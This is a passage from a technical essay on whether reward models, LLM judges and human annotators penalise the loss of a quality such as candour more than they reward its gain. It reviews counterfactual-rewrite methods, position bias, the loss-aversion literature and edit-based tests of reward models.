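because the twice-edited text is the one with the quality in the first case and the one without it in the second. A reward model with no asymmetry at all would seem to penalise losing candour more than it rewards gaining it. A third rewrite would provide a check, since a text that the editor has finished improving should gain nothing further from another round trip.

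The second assumption fails if the value of candour depends on polish. Suppose candour is worth 1.0 point in a rough answer and 0.4 in a polished one, and the original answers with candour are polished while those without it are rough. The true loss from removing candour is 0.4 points, and the true gain from adding it is 1.0. RATE polishes all the answers before comparing them, so it would estimate 0.4 for both and miss the real difference.

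A more basic failure occurs when the editor cannot restore what it took out. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a response summarising treatment options for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o was told to make it less helpful and reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o wrote a reply asking the user for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE would record a removal loss of −0.007 for this response, although the first edit had lowered the score by 0.117.

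Seven of the eight printed examples for helpfulness start from a helpful response. The first rewrite lowered their scores by 0.038 on average, and the second, which was meant to restore helpfulness, recovered none of that loss. The sample is tiny, but the problem is likely to be general, because an editor that has removed a fact must recover it from a text that no longer contains it, while one that has added a fact only has to delete it. RATE will therefore tend to underestimate the removal loss for any quality that carries information, including candour about evidence when it involves particulars such as the size of a trial. Giving the editor the deleted facts for the second rewrite would largely solve this.

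### RATE's separate results for loss and gain

Reber and colleagues used RATE to measure how sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness affect the scores of several leading reward models. The naive method had greatly overestimated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and underestimated the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be largely an artefact of naive comparisons. OffsetBias is a reward model built to correct several biases in FsfairX. It improved less on length than it appeared to under the naive method, and it may have started penalising complexity.

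They also estimated the removal loss and addition gain separately for each attribute. They say the two can differ substantially, for example for helpfulness. However, they show the values only in charts, without printed numbers, and don't state which was larger for any model or attribute. The direction matters less than it might seem, because the second rewrite often failed for helpfulness. Part of any gap could come from the editor's inability to restore deleted information, and part from differences between the responses that people had rated helpful and unhelpful.

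### Making the two edits comparable

Even a perfect correction for polish doesn't show whether the editor removed as much of the quality as it added. Reber and colleagues used one template for both directions and changed only the target word, such as "longer" or "shorter", but near-identical instructions can still lead to very different edits. When GPT-4o was asked to make the one-word response "Drama" more complex, it wrote an ornate passage about drama's "myriad forms". When it was asked to simplify that passage, it used plainer words but still wrote a full passage rather than returning to a single word.

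The wording of the instruction also determines which quality is changed. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response is a different intervention from asking for one that is more helpful and provides additional relevant information. A researcher who adds candour by asking for a precise account of the trials, but removes it by asking for a more confident tone, has measured two different things. It would be better to fix the levels of candour in advance, so that each addition and removal moves between the same two levels.

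The researcher also has to check that the edit worked and changed nothing else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, developed a thorough procedure for a similar check in a study of concept probes, which estimate from a language model's internal activations whether a text has some property, such as a positive opinion. Klein wanted edits that changed one attribute of a text and left another alone. Two LLM judges saw each original and its edited version in random order, without knowing which text was edited or which attribute should have changed. In most settings, an edit passed only if both judges found that the intended attribute had changed and the other had not, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency.

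Many edits failed. The judges accepted 93% of those that switched the gender of the person in a biography, but only 58% of those that added or removed a negation in a product review. They accepted 41% of human-written edits that changed the opinion of the food in a restaurant review while leaving the opinion of the service alone. In a pilot, the judges missed real changes in the product reviews, so Klein used a word list to confirm that the edits had added or removed a negation.

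Two LLM readers judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text, mostly where the edit added a negation. Something similar could easily happen with candour, because a sentence like "The evidence that it works is weak" is simple to delete but can contradict the next sentence when inserted into a sales pitch. A penalty for incoherence would then reduce the measured gain from adding candour but not affect the measured loss from removing it.

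In a severe case from Reber and colleagues' examples, making a response negative also made it false. GPT-4o had to make the sentiment of a response about a criminal justice degree negative, and it changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original claim. Rewriting twice doesn't separate sentiment from truth here, because both rewrites change the two together. Most of the drop may have been a penalty for the falsehood.

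Discarding bad edits can create a gap. If the checkers reject 10% of removals and 50% of additions, the remaining additions will mostly be to answers where candour was easy to add, and the two averages will cover different kinds of answer. Researchers can address this by reporting the rejection rate for each direction and keeping only prompts for which both edits passed.

The original scores must also leave room for change in both directions. Suppose an LLM judge grades from 1 to 7 and candour adds two points. If the original answers score 6, deleting candour from a candid answer lowers it to 4, but adding candour to one that lacks it can raise it only to 7, so the measured loss is 2 and the measured gain is 1. If the originals score 2, the loss is 1, because the scale stops at 1, and the gain is 2. Using originals from the middle of the scale helps, but the researcher should select them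 with one set of grades and measure the effect with another. Grades vary between runs, so an answer that got a 6 partly by luck will tend to score lower next time, even without an edit.

### When a judge sees both texts

Researchers often show an LLM judge the original and the revision together and ask which is better. This is the arrangement in which a reference point could matter, but it adds a new source of error. Let m be the log odds that the judge prefers the second text, and suppose the original always comes first. If the judge has a preference b for whatever comes second, then

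$$m_{\text{addition}} = t+b, \qquad m_{\text{removal}} = -t+b$$

A researcher who ignores b will read the first figure as a gain of t + b and the second as a loss of t − b. This creates a false gap of 2b between them, the same pattern that polish produces with a single rewrite. If the judge prefers the first text, b is negative, and the loss will look larger than the gain even if the judge has no loss aversion.

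An LLM judge's preference for one position can be extreme. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how position affects LLM judges. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of 18 judges in a dataset, chose the first response more than 99% of the time when given the same two responses in both orders. If the original always came first, this judge would reject nearly every revision, whether the revision had lost candour or gained it.

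Neutral edits make it possible to estimate b. The same editor rewrites each original without changing its candour, and the judge compares the two versions. Since t is zero for these pairs, any average preference for the second text must come from its position, from the editor's polish, or from a general liking for revisions. The researcher doesn't need to separate these causes, because all of them affect additions and removals too. The corrected figures are

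$$\text{gain} = m_{\text{addition}} - m_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{loss} = m_{\text{neutral}} - m_{\text{removal}}$$

For example, suppose the log odds are 1.5 for additions, −1.1 for removals and 0.5 for neutral edits. Before correction, the gain of 1.5 is larger than the loss of 1.1. Subtracting the neutral 0.5 from both log odds gives a gain of 1.0 and a loss of 1.6, so the loss is now larger.

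The neutral edits should change about as much text as the others. Klein used synonym swaps as placebo edits and found that they barely changed the probes' scores, but in the restaurant reviews the swaps were smaller than the edits they were meant to check. Swapping a synonym adds little of the polish that a full rewrite does, so using swaps would make the correction too small.

Showing each pair in both orders is the standard way to remove position bias, a judge's lean towards one position. But Liu and colleagues prove that averaging the resulting probabilities also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. When two responses are close in quality, measured sensitivity is about 1 − D² times its true value, where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of choosing the second. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90%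 of the time has a D of 0.8, so its measured sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

The shrinkage comes from averaging probabilities instead of log odds. If t = 1 and b = 2, the judge picks the candid answer with probability 0.95 when it comes second and 0.27 when it comes first. The average is 0.61, which converts to log odds of only 0.45. Averaging the log odds, 3 and −1, gives the correct value of 1. The shrinkage affects both loss and gain, so it is more likely to hide a gap between them than to create one. If a judge almost always picks the same position, even the log odds are hard to estimate because there are few exceptions to count.

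Swapping the order doesn't remove every bias towards revisions. If the prompt labels one text "original" and the other "revised", the judge may favour the "revised" text in either position. Neutral edits with the same labels reveal this bias, so the best design includes these edits in both orders.

### A direct test

Sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness are not virtues of character. A direct test would take one that is, such as candour about weak evidence, and apply all these controls together:

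1. Sample many answers to each prompt from one model, and keep the prompts that produce at least one candid answer and one bare answer. Each prompt then supplies one removal and one addition, so differences between subjects such as medicine and cooking cannot create a gap.
2. Have the editor rewrite each answer to the opposite state and then back, with the same facts available in both directions. Have it also make a neutral rewrite of similar size.
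3. Ask checkers who don't know the purpose of the edits to rate candour, accuracy and fluency. Keep a prompt only if both edits moved candour by the same step and left the rest alone.
4. Have the reward model score every text separately. Have the LLM judge do the same, and then compare the texts in pairs, in both orders.
5. For each prompt, subtract the addition gain from the removal loss. Average these differences and calculate a confidence interval.

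If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, about 780 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.1. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite them back, so editing 780 prompts would probably cost less than the human time needed to check the edits.

The researcher should also report both averages for the original mixture of answers, before matching by prompt. Training uses that mixture, so a gap caused by where candour appears can still affect what the policy learns. If the gap disappears once the prompts match, it came from the choice of cases. If it remains for a reward model, candour must raise the score more in answers that originally had it than in answers to the same questions that lacked it. For an LLM judge, a gap that appears only when the judge is given both texts, and remains after correcting for neutral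 edits, would be evidence of loss aversion.

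## Loss aversion in people and in their preference labels

Reward models learn from human votes, so loss aversion among annotators could make a response's score fall more for losing a virtue than it rises for gaining one. For this to happen, people must weigh losses more heavily than gains in the kind of judgement annotators make, and the extra weight must remain after a developer turns thousands of votes into one score per response.

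### How loss averse people are

In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) trace the best-known figure for loss aversion, 2.25, to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper, in which 25 graduate students from elite American universities chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman reported the median but no measure of how much the students differed. Economists still use the number in models of financial markets.

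Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles. The median was 1.69, the mean was 1.97, and about 94% were above 1, the value at which losses and gains weigh the same. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated a loss aversion coefficient of only 1.31. They used published experiments whose raw data they could get and whose lotteries mixed gains and losses, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all the data, whereas Brown and colleagues took each article's own estimate. Only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

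Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers ask the question. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, criticise a popular method that offers people a list of bets with a fixed gain and growing losses. In one list, each bet has an even chance of winning $100, and the possible loss is $10, $25, $50 or $100. The researcher calculates a loss aversion coefficient by dividing $100 by the smallest loss the person refuses. Refusing every bet gives 10, and refusing only the last three, two or one gives 4, 2 or 1. Accepting every bet counts as 0. People who pick among these five patterns at random will average 3.4, so researchers can mistake careless answers for severe loss aversion.

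Zeif and Yechiam showed that people's willingness to take a bet depends on the other bets on the list. When most of the other bets had losses smaller than the gain, only 22.8% of participants accepted a coin toss to win or lose 6. When the losses ran from $4 to $8, evenly spread around the $6 gain, 50.7% took the equal bet. In five studies with 2,001 participants, using balanced lists in random order, they found no loss aversion for small sums. Loss aversion was faint when the average loss was $40 (a coefficient of 1.16) and clearer when it was $100 (1.54).

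If loss aversion depends on the stakes, annotators are unlikely to show much of it. An annotator who reads an insomnia answer without the admission that the evidence is weak loses nothing herself. At most, she imagines a user who might waste money on a supplement. A loss aversion coefficient of 2 therefore seems high for her, although we can't check this because we have no way to convert a missing sentence into dollars.

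### The dispute over what the experiments show

Much of the evidence for loss aversion outside gambling comes from the *endowment effect*. People who own a mug typically ask more to sell it than other people will pay to buy one, and the usual explanation is that owners experience selling as a loss. But owners who don't bother to trade would produce the same gap. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, lists this inertia among several competing explanations and thinks that risky bets may offer better evidence. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, went further. They reviewed the literature and concluded that the evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. They also tried to explain why social scientists had kept believing in loss aversion.

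In one reply, *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) call that conclusion overstated. They agree, however, that loss aversion is less universal than researchers had assumed and that the endowment effect has other possible explanations. They add that journal reviewers demand more proof of rival explanations than of loss aversion itself.

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, defended the effect with five samples totalling 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. One of their studies is closer to judging chatbot answers than a lottery is, because it measured loss aversion for separate qualities of one product. They interviewed 360 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland who had recently bought a family car. Each buyer priced changes in safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation, once from a seller's position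 and once from a chooser's. They kept the two sets of questions far apart in the interview so that buyers wouldn't repeat their first price.

Buyers who knew more about an attribute, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse about that attribute but not about others, such as comfort. Mrkva and colleagues argue that people without settled views form a preference on the spot, and that those facing a loss think first about the good points of what they would give up. If annotators work the same way, an annotator who knows how to read a clinical trial should be less influenced by which insomnia answer she saw first.

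The car study still has the same weakness as the mug research. It measures the ratio of selling price to buying price, but Zeif and Yechiam found that people can show a gap between these prices without showing loss aversion when they bet. The two measures were only weakly correlated. Brown and colleagues excluded studies of selling and buying prices because many of the researchers who ran them had not set out to measure loss aversion.

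A meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt covered 109 estimates from 33 studies of shoppers' choices between brands. It found a loss aversion coefficient of 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between the studies. Loss aversion was lower when the reference point was external, such as the price of another brand on the shelf, than when it came from shoppers' memory. An annotator comparing two answers on a screen has an external reference point, so the lower estimates are probably the better guide.

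### Judgements of character and quality

None of these experiments involves a virtue. Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien came closer in *The Tipping Point of Moral Change* (2016), where they measured how much evidence people need before deciding that someone's character has changed. In one design, participants read about an ordinary office worker who begins to behave better or worse. They needed fewer bad acts to see a decline than good acts to see an improvement.

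Bad acts may count for more than good ones simply because they are better evidence, even though this looks like the asymmetry a lopsided reward model would have. Suppose decent people behave badly on 5% of occasions and nasty people on 30%. One bad act multiplies the odds that a person is nasty by 6. One good act multiplies the odds that she is decent by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, because nasty people also behave well most of the time. If each act is independent evidence, an unbiased observer would need about six good acts to offset a bad one.

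An annotator could apply the same reasoning to an answer. If she catches the insomnia answer inventing a trial, she has reason to doubt its other claims, whereas finding one accurate claim gives her little reason to trust the rest. In her vote, she would then penalize the invented trial more than she rewards the accurate claim, and it would be right for a reward model to learn this asymmetry.

The participants in Klein and O'Brien's experiments watched one person change over time, so they could compare the person with how they had been before. An annotator compares two finished answers and has no reason to see either as a worsened version of the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence for a general tendency to weigh bad conduct heavily than for any claim about deleting a good sentence.

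In *The Asymmetric Impact of Negative and Positive Attribute-Level Performance on Overall Satisfaction and Repurchase Intentions* (1998), Vikas Mittal, William Ross and Patrick Baldasare used surveys of thousands of health-care patients and car owners. Poor performance on an attribute reduced overall satisfaction more than good performance on the same attribute increased it. As performance got better or worse, each further change had a smaller effect on satisfaction. These ratings are similar to ratings of chatbot answers because both judge a whole made up of several qualities.

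But the surveys compared customers who had received different levels of service, not customers who had gained or lost a quality. The pattern could come from saturation, since a patient who already trusts her doctor gains little from a slightly better explanation. It could also come from expectations, if patients take competent care for granted and notice only its absence. A reward model could learn either effect from votes, because each level of quality has a fixed value in both.

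### Whether a comparison can record a loss

Literal loss aversion can affect a vote only if the annotator has a reference point, most naturally the response she reads first. Suppose candour is the only difference between the two insomnia answers and is worth 1 point of log odds as a gain. If she reads the bare answer first, candour is a gain, and she prefers the candid answer with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.73. If she reads the candid answer first, the bare answer's lack of candour is a loss, and if losses count double, she prefers the candid answer with probability sigmoid(2), or 0.88.

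When each order is equally common, the candid answer wins 81% of the votes, and the reward model fits that mixture. In general, if the quality is worth t as a gain and λt as a loss,

$$\text{learned gap} = \text{logit}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sigmoid}(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sigmoid}(\lambda t)\right), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With t = 1 and λ = 2, the learned gap is about 1.4. The annotators' loss aversion has raised the learned value of candour by about 40%, equally for deletions and insertions.

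The published coefficients give a sense of the range, on the doubtful assumption that a number estimated from money bets applies to sentences:

| Loss aversion coefficient | Candid answer wins when read first | Wins overall | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1.31 (Walasek and colleagues) | 79% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues) | 88% | 80% | 1.41 |
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 90% | 82% | 1.50 |

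The inflation is proportionally greater for weak preferences than for strong ones. With λ = 2, the learned value of a quality worth 0.2 in a recipe rises by half, to 0.30, while that of a quality worth 3.0 in a medical answer rises by under a quarter, to 3.67. The larger value rises proportionally less because nearly everybody already votes for the candid medical answer. In the earlier sample of candid medical answers and bare recipes, the removal loss was fifteen times the addition gain. Loss-averse annotators would reduce that ratio to about twelve.

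In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose the same kind of mixture, as a hypothesis to test, for annotators whose preferences shift under stress. They have no data on loss aversion. By their analysis, more votes wouldn't help, because fluctuations around a stable preference average out like noise, but a persistent lean in one direction remains however many people vote. In the insomnia pair, counting losses double favours the candid answer whenever it comes first and never works against it, so the lean persists.

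In most real pairs, each answer has something the other lacks. Suppose the second answer lacks the admission but includes a useful tip about sleep habits, and the admission and the tip are each worth 1 point as a gain and 2 as a loss. An annotator who reads the candid answer first sees the other as losing 2 points and gaining 1, so she stays with the candid answer 73% of the time. For the same reason, an annotator who reads the answer with the tip first chooses it 73% of the time. Over both orders, the votes split 50/50 and the learned gap is zero, as it would be without loss aversion.

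If candour is worth 1.5 and the tip is still worth 1, the learned gap is 0.53, close to the true 0.5. But a single quality worth 0.5, with nothing traded against it, would get a learned gap of 0.74. No fixed set of scores can reproduce both results exactly, so the scores of a reward model trained on a mixture of clean improvements and trades have to be a compromise between them.

### Signs of a first-read reference point

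If annotators treated the first response as a reference point, they would favour it. With λ = 2, the first response would win 73% of the even trades. It would also win about 57% of the pairs that differ in a single quality worth 1 point, because it would win 88% of the time when it has the quality and 27% when it doesn't.

The dataset that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gathered at NVIDIA leans the other way, toward Response 2. Of 24,698 written justifications for individual votes, 52.9% preferred Response 2 and 47.1% preferred Response 1. After the researchers combined the votes on each pair, Response 2 won 41.6% of the time and Response 1 won 36.5%, with the rest too close to call. A reading-order effect should be easiest to see among slight preferences, and the lean was proportionally larger there, with 18.5% of pairs slightly favoring Response 2 and 14.8% slightly favoring Response 1.

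The preference for Response 2 counts against strong loss aversion relative to the response read first, but doesn't rule it out. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and annotators' separate helpfulness ratings favoured Response 2 by a similar margin. Better second responses could hide a moderate preference for the first. The researchers also suggest a recency effect, in which the later response makes a stronger impression.

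Annotators had also rated each response separately before comparing the two, so they may not have treated either one as the starting point. A cleaner test would show each pair in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others, then measure how the preference for candour changes.

Such a test would be most informative where annotators have weak opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings and found that inconsistent answers did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers think stable preferences are likely when one response is clearly better, and less likely when the question involves contested values. Judgments of tact and emotional support probably involve contested values more often than judgments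 of correctness do.

### Standards and faults survive the averaging

The argument from reading order holds only if the annotator's reference point is the other response. She may instead compare both responses with what she expects of a competent assistant, and that expectation doesn't depend on the order in which she reads them.

In the earlier example, an insomnia answer can show three levels of candour: it can ignore the evidence, call it weak, or explain that the trials were small and short. Suppose annotators expect the middle level, and count falling one level short as −2 and exceeding it by one level as +1. They will prefer the middle answer to the lowest with probability 0.88, and the highest to the middle with probability 0.73, whichever they read first. A reward model can fit these preferences exactly with scores of −2, 0 and 1, so dropping a level from the middle lowers the score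 twice as much as gaining a level raises it.

So loss aversion can get into a reward model if annotators share a fixed standard. It is then indistinguishable from saturation, because the reward model contains only the three scores, not why people assigned them. If annotators had different standards, averaging across them would make the bend in the scores less sharp and remove some of the asymmetry.

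Negativity bias also remains after averaging over reading orders, because it doesn't depend on order. Suppose annotators give a false sentence about the supplement −2 and a true, useful one +1, relative to a neutral answer with neither. An answer containing both scores −1 and loses to the neutral answer 73% of the time.

Developers sometimes tell annotators how strong a preference to record. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues told theirs to prioritize instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in instruction following or correctness, and "much better" when, for example, only one answer was correct or the two differed greatly in readability. Annotators who follow these rules will record their strongest preferences mostly when one answer has failed at something, even if they have no negativity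 bias themselves.

The guidelines treat candour as part of correctness. Annotators should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and should regard a misleading answer as less correct. That favours the answer with the admission about the supplement. But when two answers seem otherwise tied, annotators should choose the shorter one. An annotator who thinks the admission adds nothing would therefore have to vote against it, so her vote could depend on whether she notices that leaving it out is misleading.

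### A test with graded ratings

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test a form of symmetry using the strength of annotators' preferences, which most reward models discard. Annotators rate each pair of responses on a seven-level scale, from one response being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better. The model learns a score for each response and six thresholds that divide the score differences into those seven levels.

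The symmetric version requires the same lead from both responses, so if Response 1 needs a lead of 2 points to count as "much better", Response 2 does too. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds separately. Afsharrad and colleagues included it because annotators might hesitate to strongly endorse a response but not to strongly criticise one, and they name loss aversion and negativity bias as possible causes.

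The researchers trained both versions from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two NVIDIA datasets, and tested each on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. When both versions used the same loss function, the symmetric one had the higher overall score in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average advantage was about 3.5 percentage points. They take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric.

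The result is weaker evidence about faults and merits than that conclusion implies, because the thresholds apply to the responses' positions on the annotator's screen. Suppose a false claim lowers an answer's score by 2 points and a good explanation raises it by 1. Response 1's score minus Response 2's changes by +2 when the false claim is in Response 2 and by −2 when it is in Response 1. The annotator gives mirror-image ratings in the two cases, so symmetric thresholds fit them perfectly. An annotator who chooses "Response 1 is much better" is both endorsing the first response and criticising the second, so the rating scale has no separate side for criticism. Annotators could punish faults ten times as heavily as they reward merits, and the thresholds would still be symmetric.

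If annotators read Response 1 first, use it as their reference point and count losses double, a rating that requires a felt difference of 2 would need a lead of only 1 point from Response 1 but 2 points from Response 2. Only the asymmetric model could learn these different thresholds. Its extra freedom did not help, which is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. The votes also lean towards Response 2, which is consistent with this.

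This evidence is weak, though. The asymmetric version can represent everything the symmetric version can, by learning mirrored thresholds, and it adds only three numbers to the billions of weights, so overfitting them is unlikely to explain the 3.5-point loss. Chance variation in training is a more likely reason, since the researchers used a single random seed and found that the scores can become unstable while thresholds jump between values.

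In another experiment, they randomly moved annotators' ratings up or down by one level for between 25% and 100% of the training examples, then retrained the symmetric model. Average accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original ratings, and was highest when they altered every rating. Accuracy can evidently differ by three or four points without any meaningful change in the preferences. If accuracy can stay this high after every rating is altered, the benchmark is unlikely to reveal a mild asymmetry in the ratings.

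Comparing the learned thresholds directly would be more informative. For negativity bias, the model would also need information on how the responses differ. A researcher could label each pair by whether the losing response has a fault or the winning one has an extra merit, then compare ratings for pairs that independent judges consider equally far apart.

### What annotators write about their choices

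Annotators' explanations could help with that labelling. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to explain every preference in writing, and the typical explanation is four sentences long. About 98% of the full explanations mention both responses. In principle, a reader could count how often annotators chose a response for its merits and how often they chose it because the other had a fault.

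The researchers don't report separately how often explanations used positive and negative words. From the 500 most frequent words, they picked out those related to each quality. For correctness, they found six positive words, such as "accurate" and "informative", and nine negative ones, such as "false" and "missing". For coherence, they found five positive words and eight negative ones. The shares they report, 12.9% of explanations for correctness and 3.5% for coherence, combine positive, negative and neutral words.

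The longer list of negative words fits Rozin and Royzman's observation that people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. The list's length doesn't show how often annotators cite faults, since "correct" alone could appear more often than all nine negative words together.

The researchers also had a language model classify what each explanation discussed. It found correctness in 61.4% of them and truthfulness in 16.0%, but politeness in only 0.6% and empathy in 0.5%. They asked it neutral questions, such as whether an explanation discussed how truthful the responses were, so praise for honesty and complaints about dishonesty were counted together. The low figures for politeness and empathy suggest that a reward model can learn little from this dataset about tact, whether lost or gained. Those figures may be low partly because the guidelines direct attention to instructions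 and facts.

The sample explanations in the guidelines suggest a link between faults and strong preferences. The explanation for "slightly better" cites the winner's style, formatting and additional facts, and the one for "better" cites the winner's additional information. The one for "much better" cites the loser's faults, which were using capital letters where the prompt required lower case and getting facts about respiration wrong. Annotators who learned from these three teaching examples might reproduce the pattern whatever their own inclinations.

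A full count would also need a baseline for how many faults and merits the answers contain. If 70% of explanations cited a fault, annotators might be giving faults extra weight, or the losing answers might contain more faults than the winning answers contain distinctive merits. To tell which, a researcher would have to list the faults and merits in each pair without seeing the votes, then check which ones the annotators mentioned.

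## What tests of reward models show

Annotators' explanations are indirect evidence about a reward model, because the model may not learn what the annotators had in mind. A researcher can instead edit responses and see how a trained model's scores change. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked and used GPT-4o to either worsen the preferred response or improve the rejected one. Each edit targeted one of 15 attributes, such as correctness, clarity, harmlessness or appropriateness (which includes politeness). GPT-4o first identified the words relevant to the attribute, then focused its changes on them.

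An edit counted as a flip if it reversed the model's preference. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. To flip the preference, a worsening edit must lower the preferred response's score by more than 2 points, or an improving edit must raise the rejected response's score by more than 2. The threshold is the same for both edits, so the two flip rates are comparable.

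The researchers tested three small reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. The response pairs came from the "harmless" and "helpful" parts of HH-RLHF, where most answers are one or a few sentences long, and from HelpSteer2, where they run to about 800 words. As a baseline, GPT-4o also made 15 random changes to each response without being given an attribute. The table shows how often at least one of the 15 edits flipped the preference.

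| Dataset | Worsening the preferred response | Improving the rejected response | Random edits to the preferred response | Random edits to the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 76% | 85% | 64% | 38% |
| Helpful | 81% | 98% | 84% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 39% | 86% | 5% |

Gaining quality flipped more preferences than losing it on the helpful data, but on HelpSteer2 losing quality flipped more than twice as many as gaining it. The 9-point difference on the harmless data may be due to chance, since it is about as large as the variation between batches of 30 pairs.

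Length probably explains part of the contrast. Editing one attribute of a two-sentence answer can replace most of the text, and GPT-4o writes better answers than the older models behind HH-RLHF. In a quarter of the helpful comparisons, all 15 improving edits flipped the preference, which suggests that almost any rewrite by GPT-4o was enough. One bad passage can still ruin an 800-word answer, but improving one passage may not be enough to fix a weak one. The researchers also kept only the HelpSteer2 pairs in which people had rated one response higher on all five of the dataset's scales, so repairing one weakness in the losing response would usually leave several others.

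The removal figures may partly reflect a penalty for disturbing a good answer in any way, rather than for losing a particular quality. On the helpful and HelpSteer2 data, the random edits flipped the preference for the better response slightly more often than deliberate damage to a chosen attribute did, possibly because the random edits changed the meaning more. A careless change is more likely to spoil a good answer than to fix a bad one, and this would be true even if the reward model weighed gains and losses equally.

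### What a flip rate measures

A flip rate measures how often an edit reverses the preference between two responses, not the average change in score. If the responses score 2 points apart, edits that always add 1.9 points to the lower-scoring one never flip the preference. Edits that take 1 point off the higher-scoring one half the time and 2.5 points the other half flip it in 50% of cases, although their average effect is smaller, at 1.75 points.

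Flip rates also depend only on how the model ranks responses, so stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale doesn't change them. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it also can't detect flattening in the overall score. A reward model with a strongly saturated score could have identical flip rates in both directions.

A test that counts a success whenever any of 15 edits flips the preference makes small effects look large. If each edit independently had a 5% chance of flipping the preference, at least one would do so in 54% of comparisons. If the chance were 20%, this would rise to 96%.

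The more serious problem is that Jiang and colleagues didn't match the strength of the edits. They showed GPT-4o both responses and their scores, and told it to edit one to be better or worse than the other. GPT-4o's task was therefore to reverse the ranking, and it could make as large a change as seemed necessary. When improving a response, it could also borrow from the better one. The rates reflect GPT-4o's success at this task as well as the reward models' sensitivity to each attribute.

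The attributes only partly cover virtues. The researchers considered honesty but relabelled it "avoid-to-answer", meaning whether a response dodges the question, which differs from candour about weak evidence. The three reward models are also old. Fein and colleagues tested one of them in 2026, and it was the only one of their five models that they did not describe as close to the state of the art.

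Many responses in the harmless data ask something like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o often made them less appropriate by inserting "the hell". In a follow-up on politeness, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of these original and altered responses. The three small models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of pairs, compared with 30% and 15% for two stronger models with 8 billion parameters.

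### The important attributes differ by direction

Jiang and colleagues ranked the 15 attributes by how often editing each one flipped the preference, once for edits that worsened the attribute and once for edits that improved it. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of attributes in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. Across the three models and three datasets, tau ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. For unrelated rankings of 15 items, tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so only the highest value is clearly beyond chance.

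Noise in the flip rates is unlikely to be the main reason the rankings differ between directions. For edits in the same direction, tau between pairs of reward models was 0.47 to 0.79 on the helpful and HelpSteer2 data. But all the models scored the same edited texts. If GPT-4o changes a text much more when it worsens correctness than when it improves it, every model will rank correctness high in one direction and low in the other.

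The two responses in a pair also differ in how much an edit can change them. The researchers edited every pair along all 15 attributes, whether or not the two responses differed on them. If the rejected response is already correct but dull, an edit can add little correctness to it but can still remove a lot from the preferred response. We can then infer little about gains from a ranking based on losses, even for a reward model that values correctness equally in both responses.

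### Edits in both directions on newer models

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, largely avoid this problem. They trained language models to propose specific behaviours, such as answering the question before giving context, that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They kept a behaviour only if it was clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scoring one. GPT-5-mini then added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An addition succeeded if the score rose by any amount, and a removal succeeded if it fell.

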